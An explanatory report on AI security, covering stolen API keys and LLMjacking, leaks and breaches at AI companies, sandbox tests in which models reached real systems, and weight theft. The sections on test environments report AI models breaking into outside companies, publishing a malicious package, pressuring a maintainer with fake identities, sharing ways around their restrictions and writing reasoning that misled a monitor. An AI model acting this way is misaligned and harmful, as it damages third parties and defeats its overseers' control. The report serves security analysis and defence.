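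One operator sent the decoy the complete instructions for an attack agent, a program that lets a model plan and carry out a task by itself. The instructions were to find vulnerable computers, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that would earn cryptocurrency for the attacker. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The request included about 74 tools.

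The operator also included text meant to persuade a commercial model not to refuse, so they evidently expected some of the models they reached to still have safeguards. Nobody knows how well the agent would have worked, because the decoy recorded the instructions without running them.

A honeypot is good evidence of what attackers are trying to do. It can show that people are hunting for exposed models, which kinds they look for, what they send when they think they have found one, and how soon they arrive. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that attempts to exploit an exposed AI service begin within hours after it appears in scan results.

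The number of attacks and attackers could be far lower than the 127,000 requests, because one person can send many requests and switch addresses between them. A day after the agent's instructions arrived, for example, the attackers switched to a different address and sent the decoy a script for installing cryptocurrency software. The count also includes requests from researchers who scan the internet for exposed systems.

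A honeypot also cannot show how many real services attackers have taken over or what damage they did with them. It misses anyone who already has a working key, since that person has no reason to search for an open server. The security company GreyNoise recorded more than 91,000 sessions on its decoys between October 2025 and January 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm*. Symantec counted requests rather than sessions and used a different decoy, so comparing the two totals would not reveal whether the activity is growing.

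Other researchers have seen similar attempts. In June Sysdig described an attack tool that ran on somebody else's exposed model. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that the operator was testing the tool and her team had not seen it used against anyone. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes several operators who connected attack tools or coding agents to decoys. At least one of these operators had not yet chosen a target. These cases show that attackers want to run hacking agents at other people's expense, but they are poor evidence of how much harm has followed.

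Most of this is not directly relevant to the restricted models, because customers never receive those models' weights. An attacker who takes over a company's own model server usually gets an open-weight model that they could have downloaded anyway. They save the cost of running it, and no AI company can ban their account. An exposed gateway is more serious, because it connects a company's software to its paid accounts with AI developers. Anyone who can use the gateway can use those accounts, with any special permissions the accounts have.

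### Whether stolen keys reach restricted models

There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone using a stolen key to access a restricted cyber model. Published accounts of LLMjacking concern ordinary commercial models and exposed servers. Outsiders did use Mythos, but nobody has reported that they stole a key.

A thief who steals an ordinary customer's key should not be able to use a restricted model, if the developer checks each account's permissions, and would still face the classifiers on the public model. An approved holder's key can be worth much more, because the developer relaxes its safeguards for that account and the server cannot distinguish the thief's requests from the holder's. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards stopped every attack attempt from an ordinary account and none of those made under Red Team Access.

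Microsoft's Azure service, which Storm-2139 targeted, already had this weakness. Microsoft gives some trusted customers full control of the content filters. It also lets approved customers turn off abuse monitoring, and it stores no prompts for those who do. A thief with such a customer's key could get weaker filters and leave Microsoft no prompts to examine later.

The absence of a public case is only weak evidence that no one has stolen a key to a hacking model. A reseller needs many customers, and their heavy use creates a large bill that the victim is likely to notice. Someone with a key to a hacking model would do better to keep it secret, use it rarely or sell it privately to one buyer. The victim may then not notice the theft, and a company that does notice may prefer not to disclose it. Advertisements are unreliable evidence too, since a reseller that claims to offer the most advanced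 models may be lying.

There are also reasons to expect fewer thefts of this kind. Far fewer organisations hold the restricted models than ordinary ones, and Anthropic requires those in its two higher tiers to turn off API keys in its developer console. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to a list of network addresses. These measures make it unlikely that someone could use either company's most dangerous models with just a key found in public code.

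Cloud accounts may be a weaker point. Glasswing's members could reach Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through Anthropic. Google found that LLMjackers most often got in with a stolen cloud credential. An organization that turns off its Anthropic keys could still be exposed if a thief takes over the cloud account it uses to reach the model.

### What the defences leave open

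Short-lived credentials work best against old leaks. If a key expires after a few days, it will probably be useless by the time a thief finds it in published code, unlike the credentials from 2022 that still worked in 2026. A thief who gets a fresh key can still do a lot before it expires. Anthropic's Defense Access keys last up to seven days, and the thief who supplied Jet Night needed less than eight hours.

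Expiry also fails if the thief can issue new keys. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's finding that the group UNC6993 tried to create more API keys inside victims' cloud projects. Another attacker kept creating and deleting temporary accounts to get around usage limits. If an intruder can create keys, cancelling the original one is not enough, and the victim has to remove the intruder from the cloud account. Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which makes sign-in software, recommends that each credential also work only for the model its user needs. This would prevent a key for routine work from being used to access a restricted model, but an intruder who controls the account may be able to change the key's permissions too.

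Developers can also tie a key to a device or network, which stops a reseller who copies the key to a distant server but not an intruder inside the victim's network. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intruder who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. In another case, a thief disguised a resale operation's address as one of the victim's own machines, which would have made the traffic less suspicious to anyone who checked.

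Requiring a hardware key at sign-in stops a thief who has only a password. But after someone signs in, the service usually gives their browser or software a session token, a temporary credential that saves them from signing in again for each request. The group UNC6993 set up a fake page for joining a community of AI users and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained an active token, which let the attackers bypass both passwords and extra login checks. A hardware key would not necessarily have prevented this, since the victims had already signed in. Requests made with an API key usually need no sign-in, so requiring a hardware key does little to protect an account that still allows API keys.

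Spending alerts are useful against resellers because a sudden bill of $100,000 is hard to miss, and a firm spending limit can stop the loss before anyone reads the alert. Mandiant also recommends watching for changes to AI services, because in several cases the attackers switched on services that the victim had switched off. An alert at that moment could arrive before most of the charges. However, the AI company treats the thief's requests as normal use, so the customer may be the one who has to notice the problem.

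These alerts are much less likely to catch a thief who wants only a few exploits. Morin warns that a thief who does not automate heavy use "might fly under the radar". If the second-hand figure for OpenAI's Linux work is right, each exploit cost about $1,300, which a large security team could easily mistake for its own spending. The thief's requests may also look much like an approved team's, so the legitimate holder would have to check which of its staff made each request and whether they were working on that target at the time.

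## Exposed files and breached suppliers at AI companies

A thief with a stolen key can use a model only until someone cancels the key. In 2026 AI companies and their suppliers also lost control of draft announcements, source code, staff records, customers' data and, in one case, some unfinished models. None of these incidents is known to have released the weights of a leading developer's model, but some of the exposed material could help an intruder get closer to such a model.

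### Anthropic's two mistakes in March 2026

On 26 March Fortune told Anthropic that nearly 3,000 unpublished files connected with the company's blog were exposed. Anyone who knew how to request them could get them without logging in. Anthropic kept the files in the system that ran its website, which made every upload public unless someone marked it private (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*). Anthropic secured the files the same day.

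Most of the files were leftover images, banners and logos, but they also included a draft announcement of Mythos, which Anthropic described as the most capable model it had trained and one that posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Others described a private retreat for European chief executives. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up the system, and said the drafts did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. The files contained no model weights and gave no access to a model. The same oversight would have exposed nothing if the system had kept uploads private by default.

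Five days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update containing an internal debugging file went to a public site where developers download software. The release exposed about 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files, including unreleased features and internal data on how well models performed.

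The code was part of the tool's harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other programs and sets some of its guardrails. It did not include the model's weights, and Anthropic said it contained no sensitive customer data or credentials. Someone with the code would still need an account to use the model, but Anthropic could not take the code back. Quartz, citing CNBC, reports that a post linking to it had more than 21 million views within hours.

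Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought someone had bypassed the normal release checks. Anthropic denied this to Fortune, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. If Anthropic is right, its checks were running but failed to stop the release of half a million lines of code. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with an early version of Claude Code in February 2025. An automatic check that blocks any release containing an unexpected file would probably have prevented the second leak.

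Paz worried more about the code revealing how Anthropic's internal systems work than about it giving anyone direct access to the models. A skilled attacker might use knowledge of those systems to look for ways around the safeguards.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In early October the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems. The Washington Post reported this on 26 October, according to 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*. Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report security flaws.

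Cathedral says its AI agents needed less than 12 hours. They exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration. Inc. Russia, citing the Post, says the agents found ways to reach meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and messages on the workplace chat service Slack in which staff discussed Anthropic's most advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. It said Cathedral did not reach its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models. In TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access "the same day". It found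 no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It also switched off the affected tools until their suppliers confirmed the fixes.

The two companies disagree more about Cathedral's conduct than about what it gained access to. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and that it exaggerated the consequences for national security. Cathedral says it minimised its access to data, in line with industry practice. Cathedral has not named the software, for security reasons, so outsiders can check little of this.

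Before those 12 hours, Cathedral had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. This suggests that Anthropic protected its own software better than the tools it bought. Anthropic's monitoring also did better than it had with the group that used Mythos. It caught "some" of the activity, but how much it missed is unclear.

Cathedral has a commercial reason to make the break-in sound serious. It sells cybersecurity services, and getting into one of the best-known AI companies is excellent advertising. Investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion, and three federal agencies have recently signed contracts with it. Anthropic has reason to play the break-in down because it is preparing to go public. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI startup Cognition, who studied the findings. He called them serious and thought Anthropic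 could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

An unnamed senior US official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese were potentially not far behind, but he gave no evidence that China had done it.

### The risk from ordinary business software

A company can keep its model weights on closely guarded servers and still run its sales, hiring and internal chat on the same products as other companies. These products are useful partly because they connect to each other. A sales tool may have standing permission to read a customer database, and an intruder who takes over the tool gets that permission too.

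In August 2025 attackers broke into Salesloft, which made a chatbot called Drift for companies' websites. They stole the credentials that connected Drift to its customers' databases at Salesforce, another supplier, and copied data from hundreds of organisations. One victim, the internet company Cloudflare (2025), found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data. Customers had included them in messages to its support staff. Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of the tokens and replaced them all.

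AI developers had already had similar security problems. In 2025, hackers broke into one of Google's Salesforce databases but took only basic business information, such as names and contact details, according to PYMNTS's *Google Says Hackers Stole Customer Info in Salesforce Data Breach*.

The Slack messages are a greater concern for containment, because staff use chat to discuss how they build and protect a model. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* reports that an Anthropic developer who resigned in September had publicly criticised the company for discussing critical work on ordinary services such as Slack. Anthropic could move the most sensitive discussions to a separate system, though this would make it harder for teams to work together. It could also limit what each outside tool can read, which would be less inconvenient.

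### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI hosts open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. Some customers also train their own versions there, so the company may hold their data and unfinished models as well as their passwords and keys.

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that an intruder had used its internal credentials to access secrets customers had stored for testing models. It initially said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or personal information, but later found that the losses included account and billing information and, for a limited number of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models", according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

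The second breach began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and run their own program, which led to the loss of more customer data, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, says the attackers got access to tens of thousands of files.

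Reports differ on when the partly built models were stolen. UNN places the theft in the first breach, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, places it in the second. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the models as unfinished weights, so weights were lost, although nobody has publicly identified the models. They were probably customers' versions of open-weight models, and there is no report that Fireworks hosted a restricted hacking model. A thief could try to finish training them, but starting from the public original might work just as well.

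The danger of keeping many companies' models with one host was already known. In 2024, researchers from Wiz, a cloud security company, broke into three AI hosting services and reached other customers' private models and data, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). They got around the software barriers that the services relied on to separate customers. The researchers reported the flaws, and the services fixed them.

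Personal data made up much of the known loss at Fireworks. Inc. Russia reports that Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers that thieves took details such as their names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Notion, which makes workplace software, lost transcripts of customers' conversations with its AI assistant. Notion says the loss affected fewer than 1 per cent of its workspaces, and that most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them.

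Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep Notion's customer data, which should have protected those customers, but Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some. Notion also had to rely on Fireworks to find out which data was affected. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told it on 2 November about a small set of data, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed the final set, which included the chats.

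If a security team used a hacking model through a supplier that broke such a promise, the supplier could hold a record of unpatched flaws without the team knowing.

### Keys stolen in the October breaches

Fireworks was one of at least 14 AI development platforms that reported security incidents in October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz, which compiled the count, found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame a single group. In the incidents with public details, attackers looked for the settings where customers store passwords and keys, especially keys to AI models. One of the companies, Zeabur, is shutting down because of its breach.

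These thefts gave outsiders access to leading models. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, tracked keys stolen from two businesses through one of the breached platforms. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested the keys with a request for Claude Fable 5.1. When that failed, they tried the less restricted Opus 5.5, which worked. Four days later, one of the keys was used for about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, around 90 per cent of which succeeded. The other key, which had tighter restrictions, turned up after a week in what looked like a resale operation and was used for more than a million successful requests in 13 hours.

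The first key also let the thieves use GPT-6 Astra, but Fable still refused them. Read and McCarthy do not report any access to Mythos or to OpenAI's specialised hacking models.

The delay before heavy use gave the owners several days in which to cancel the keys, provided someone told them about the theft.

### How one leak helps the next intruder

Cursor, a maker of programming tools that SpaceX owns, was another Fireworks customer. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes how the attackers moved from one company to the other:

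1. They obtained a key that Cursor had given Fireworks for sharing data.
2. They used it to copy records of customers' sessions with AI coding agents, mostly from 2025. Some of these contained credentials that nobody had removed.
3. Those credentials got them into business tools that Cursor used, where they found archived code, support records and more credentials.
4. On 29 October they used a stolen internal credential to put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace.

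The attackers used a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension to exploit customers' trust in Anthropic without having to break into the company. The copy tried to give them lasting remote access to users' computers. According to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, it was available for about 11 hours and affected up to 5,000 users, though Cursor said a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights.

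Cursor had noticed unusual activity earlier, cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced the credentials it knew were exposed. But TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that the attackers already had a credential that let them publish extensions. Removing credentials from the session records before storing or sharing them would have stopped the attack much earlier. Nobody has reported that any affected user worked for an approved holder of a restricted model, but if one did, the attackers might have gained control of a computer with access to that model.

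This is good evidence that stolen credentials lead to further intrusions, but leaked files can help an intruder even if they contain no credentials. An intruder who knows the name of an unreleased model knows what to search for. One who has source code can look for weaknesses without sending test requests that the company might notice. Staff records show who works on a model and whom they normally hear from, which makes it easier to write a convincing message in a colleague's name. Salary data and job offers could help a foreign agency choose whom to offer money. This information can also stay useful for longer than a stolen key, because a company can replace a key in minutes but not its staff or the design of its systems.

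The evidence that this happens is weaker. The clearest example is the Discord group that gained access to Mythos, reportedly with help from details in the Mercor breach, though only one anonymous person has said the breach helped. Anthropic's exposed files had also revealed the model's name 12 days before the launch, but the contractor whose access the group used might have known the name anyway.

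No public report connects the Claude Code source or the records Cathedral saw to a later intrusion. Such a connection would be hard to find because a company's logs rarely show where an intruder learned a model's name or an employee's role, though they can show that the intruder used a particular stolen key.

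## Test environments that let models reach real systems

In 2026 several AI developers found that their models had broken into real companies while authorised testers were using them. Containment failed because the models did things their owners had not allowed, mostly in test environments that should have been cut off from the internet but were not.

Developers test a model's hacking ability before release to decide what safeguards it needs. In a common test, the capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a made-up scenario and must break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of information. Testers switch off the misuse classifiers, which would otherwise hide what the model can do. They usually run the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, which is the main protection for everyone else while the classifiers are off.

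### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. All three incidents happened in tests with Irregular, which builds and runs such exercises for AI developers. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, also in an exercise that Irregular had built. The four incidents involved seven runs (single attempts at an exercise), each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

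| Model | Runs | What it did to outside systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's information | The run reached its usage limit |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Entered a company's systems and copied user data; in one run, deleted a user's account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
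| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

The Mythos 5 package could have done much more damage. The model put it on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and PyPI removed it within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware.

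Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the connection. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) includes a somewhat different account. According to a source, the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, but the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each expected something different.

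Irregular's position falls between these accounts. According to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, the company says it gave the models internet access "unintentionally", but also that full tests of hacking ability need it. Perhaps Irregular opened the connection for some tests and left it open for others that its customers thought were offline. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation and often changes the settings between experiments, which would make such a mistake easier to make. Anthropic accepts that checking every path to the internet before the tests began would have helped, and either company could have done this.

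Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed one, and by the next day had identified the three disclosed that month. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found the fourth in August, about seven months after it happened in January. The evidence had already been in Anthropic's records. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the incidents either.

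Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts (records of what a model did) that also involved internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which makes it fairly unlikely that Anthropic has missed another like them.

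Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500 (0.004 per cent). This excludes the fourth incident, whose transcript was outside the 141,006. That rate is a poor measure of the danger of an open connection, because the total may include many runs that Irregular or Anthropic had properly sealed. The rate for the exercise that went wrong four times with Opus 4.7 could be far higher, but Anthropic did not say how often it ran that exercise. A rate of seven runs in 481 million would be meaningless, because the larger search also covered training records and tests unrelated to hacking.

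In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (whether models act as their developer intends). The models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. By September Anthropic thought they had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It showed other copies of Mythos 5 the responses from the incident one at a time, and they judged 79 per cent to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement in its written reasoning for only about 1 per cent of its actions.

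The models' own judgement was a poor substitute for isolating the test environments. The research model that stopped by itself did so after recognising a real company, but when Anthropic replayed the run many times from that point, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

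### One supplier with several customers

Irregular also tested models for OpenAI and Meta. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from all three developers had compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

The OpenAI case closely resembles the one involving Opus 4.7. OpenAI says its models were also told they had no internet access. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the models broke into the real website. Meta confirmed that its evaluator's misconfiguration gave its model, Muse Spark 1.1, internet access and that the model exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. According to ComplexDiscovery, The Information also reported that the model altered the company's internal environment, but Meta has not confirmed this.

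Irregular says the disclosed cases all stem from one underlying issue. According to CTech, Irregular's engineers invented a company name for a single scenario and did not realise that it was also a real domain. This explains the OpenAI case and the Opus 4.7 runs well, but not everything Anthropic describes. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a different exercise, and Mythos 5 reached PyPI without any confusion over a company name. Blocking internet access would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, whereas checking the name would have protected only one company.

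Models from more than one developer may have attacked the same company. Opus 4.7 found accounts on the company's system that looked like they had been created by earlier capture-the-flag players, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances created them. These could have been other Claude runs or another developer's models working on the same scenario.

A mistake by a shared supplier can affect all of its customers, and each customer may assume that the supplier has checked its own work. But a shared supplier can also pass a warning from one customer to the others. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about its case two days later. If each developer had used a different tester, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

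Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during a test is a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular stressed that the incidents involved neither a sandbox escape nor "a sophisticated cyber action". According to The Record, this description is at odds with some of what Anthropic disclosed. Irregular is right that the models did not have to break out, but that makes its own mistake look worse.

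### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In the incident that prompted Anthropic's search, by contrast, OpenAI had isolated its test environment. Its models used a zero-day to get out, then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that OpenAI later said the models had compromised four services in all.

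Checking for an open connection would probably not have prevented this. Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture told Alspach that such tests need a true air gap, meaning no connection to any other network. That is difficult for an outside tester, whose environment has to connect to the model on the developer's servers. The developer could avoid the connection by giving the tester a copy of the weights, but a thief could then steal that copy from the tester and keep it permanently.

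### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In a July test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also turned off the developers' classifiers. The test therefore measured how the models behaved with an open connection, and its results should not count as a leak.

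AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs (8.2 per cent). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it. According to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), Anthropic later called the model's behaviour in this test severe.

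AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These numbers are small, and the runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but models also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it.

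AISI's 8 per cent is compatible with Anthropic's 0.004 per cent. Every model in AISI's test had an open connection and a hard task, while many of the runs Anthropic reviewed may have had no way to reach outside systems. AISI's figure is probably the better guide to what can happen when a tester leaves a connection open by mistake, though it comes from one challenge and cannot give a general rate.

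AISI noticed the problem much sooner than Anthropic did. The behaviour began on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The early detection was partly luck, because the alert came from general monitoring, and an agent that had not used Tor might have continued for longer. AISI says it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

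In another case, agents were active online on a large scale before anyone noticed. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that independent researchers found about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site during a web research task to share answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI confirmed the incident.

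### New rules for testers and evidence that they work

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models after the July incidents. In August Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its security work earlier in the year had missed third-party tests "above all". It has resumed the tests and asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to these practices:

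- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape the sandbox under close human supervision, so that the tester can fix any weakness.
- The tester confirms that the model can solve the exercise within the rules.
- The instructions say what the model may and may not do. They should say "You should not access the internet" rather than claim that there is no access.
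- A monitor watches each run as it happens and stops it if the model goes beyond the exercise.

Anthropic's replays of the incidents provide some evidence about these measures. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69 per cent of replays, but in none when its instructions said that access was prohibited. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it immediately in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns after the reminder. The Mythos 5 incident lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a rule that appears only at the start may not remain effective for a whole run.

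Letting a model give up also seems to help. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the run going. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a working way to quit without penalty, the model quit in every replay within four turns of losing its original target.

Monitoring has had mixed results. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. But access to the reasoning can also help, since the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was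 causing.

All these tests used incidents that Anthropic already knew about. They suggest that Anthropic would catch a repeat, but are weaker evidence that it would catch a new kind of incident. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to its transcripts and staff for an investigation.

Newer models behave better in Anthropic's simulations, but not well enough to be tested without a closed sandbox. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs of a simulated exercise, compared with 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 31 per cent for Opus 5. Rates outside the simulation are probably lower, because the simulation software was set up to provoke bad behaviour.

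Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor's unnamed source. That should prevent a repeat of this particular mistake, but it makes the tests somewhat less realistic. Irregular says it has no active issues, though its audit is still under way. It has promised a white paper without giving a date. One critic of Irregular's account of what went wrong told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". AISI is adding tighter network controls and real-time monitoring, and is checking past tests for similar behaviour.

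A developer can also reduce the risk by using fewer outside testers. Muncaster, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. This removes one test environment that could go wrong, but the model is then examined by one fewer independent organisation.

Approved customers face a similar problem, because Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards for them too. In August, Anthropic was still developing rules for these partners. Many of them cannot seal the model off because their work includes testing real systems. They have to rely more on clear limits and on someone watching what the model does.

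## Theft of model weights

When the UK AI Security Institute's monitoring caught its test agents attacking real targets, staff were able to shut down every run within an hour. Nobody could shut down a stolen model running on a thief's own computers, which makes the theft of weights the worst loss a developer can suffer.

### What the thief gains and still needs

A thief can run a stolen model without the developer seeing how it is used, and without the misuse classifiers, which stay on the developer's servers. The model will still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but the thief can weaken those refusals with further training, as people already do with open-weight models.

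A developer can end the misuse of a hosted model quickly once it finds out. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a document from Anthropic, describes an incident in April. Contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which let them use Mythos Preview, a restricted hacking model, for about two weeks. This is probably the incident that Bloomberg reported, although Bloomberg's source had not mentioned a key. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Cutting off access was enough because the contractors had not taken the model's weights.

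Restricting who may use a model does little to protect its weights from theft. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, which the public can use with stricter classifiers. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5's too. Anthropic has to run those weights on enough machines to serve all its customers, and each copy needs protection.

The thief still needs computing power, engineers and some knowledge of how the model is put together. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, put the computing cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Training one cost far more, reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND thought a thief might be able to work out the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, from the weights alone.

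Running a stolen model is harder than one might guess from the price per token. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so running it requires many specialised chips and people who can make them work together. That probably rules out most lone hackers. A government could manage it, and a rich ransomware gang could perhaps rent the chips, though the cloud company might notice. A thief who can't run the model can still sell the weights to someone who can, or publish them.

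### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal a company's model weights. Many are familiar from other thefts. Attackers use stolen passwords and zero-days, exploit misconfigured systems, compromise suppliers and bribe staff. Others are much rarer, including an armed break-in and a military takeover. Eight are probably feasible only for states and similarly capable organisations.

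The experts also estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance (RAND, 2024). These figures are rounded opinions about one step in a theft from an average technology company with only basic security, so they are not the odds that a state could steal OpenAI's weights.

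The security levels match five kinds of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should usually withstand | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | A second proof of identity at sign-in, besides a password |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff computers |
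| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | A limit, built into the hardware, on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except those in use for customers |

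Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure does not expose the weights. A company cannot make up for a gap in one area with extra effort in another. If it guards its main copy well but leaves a second on a weaker server, a thief can take that one.
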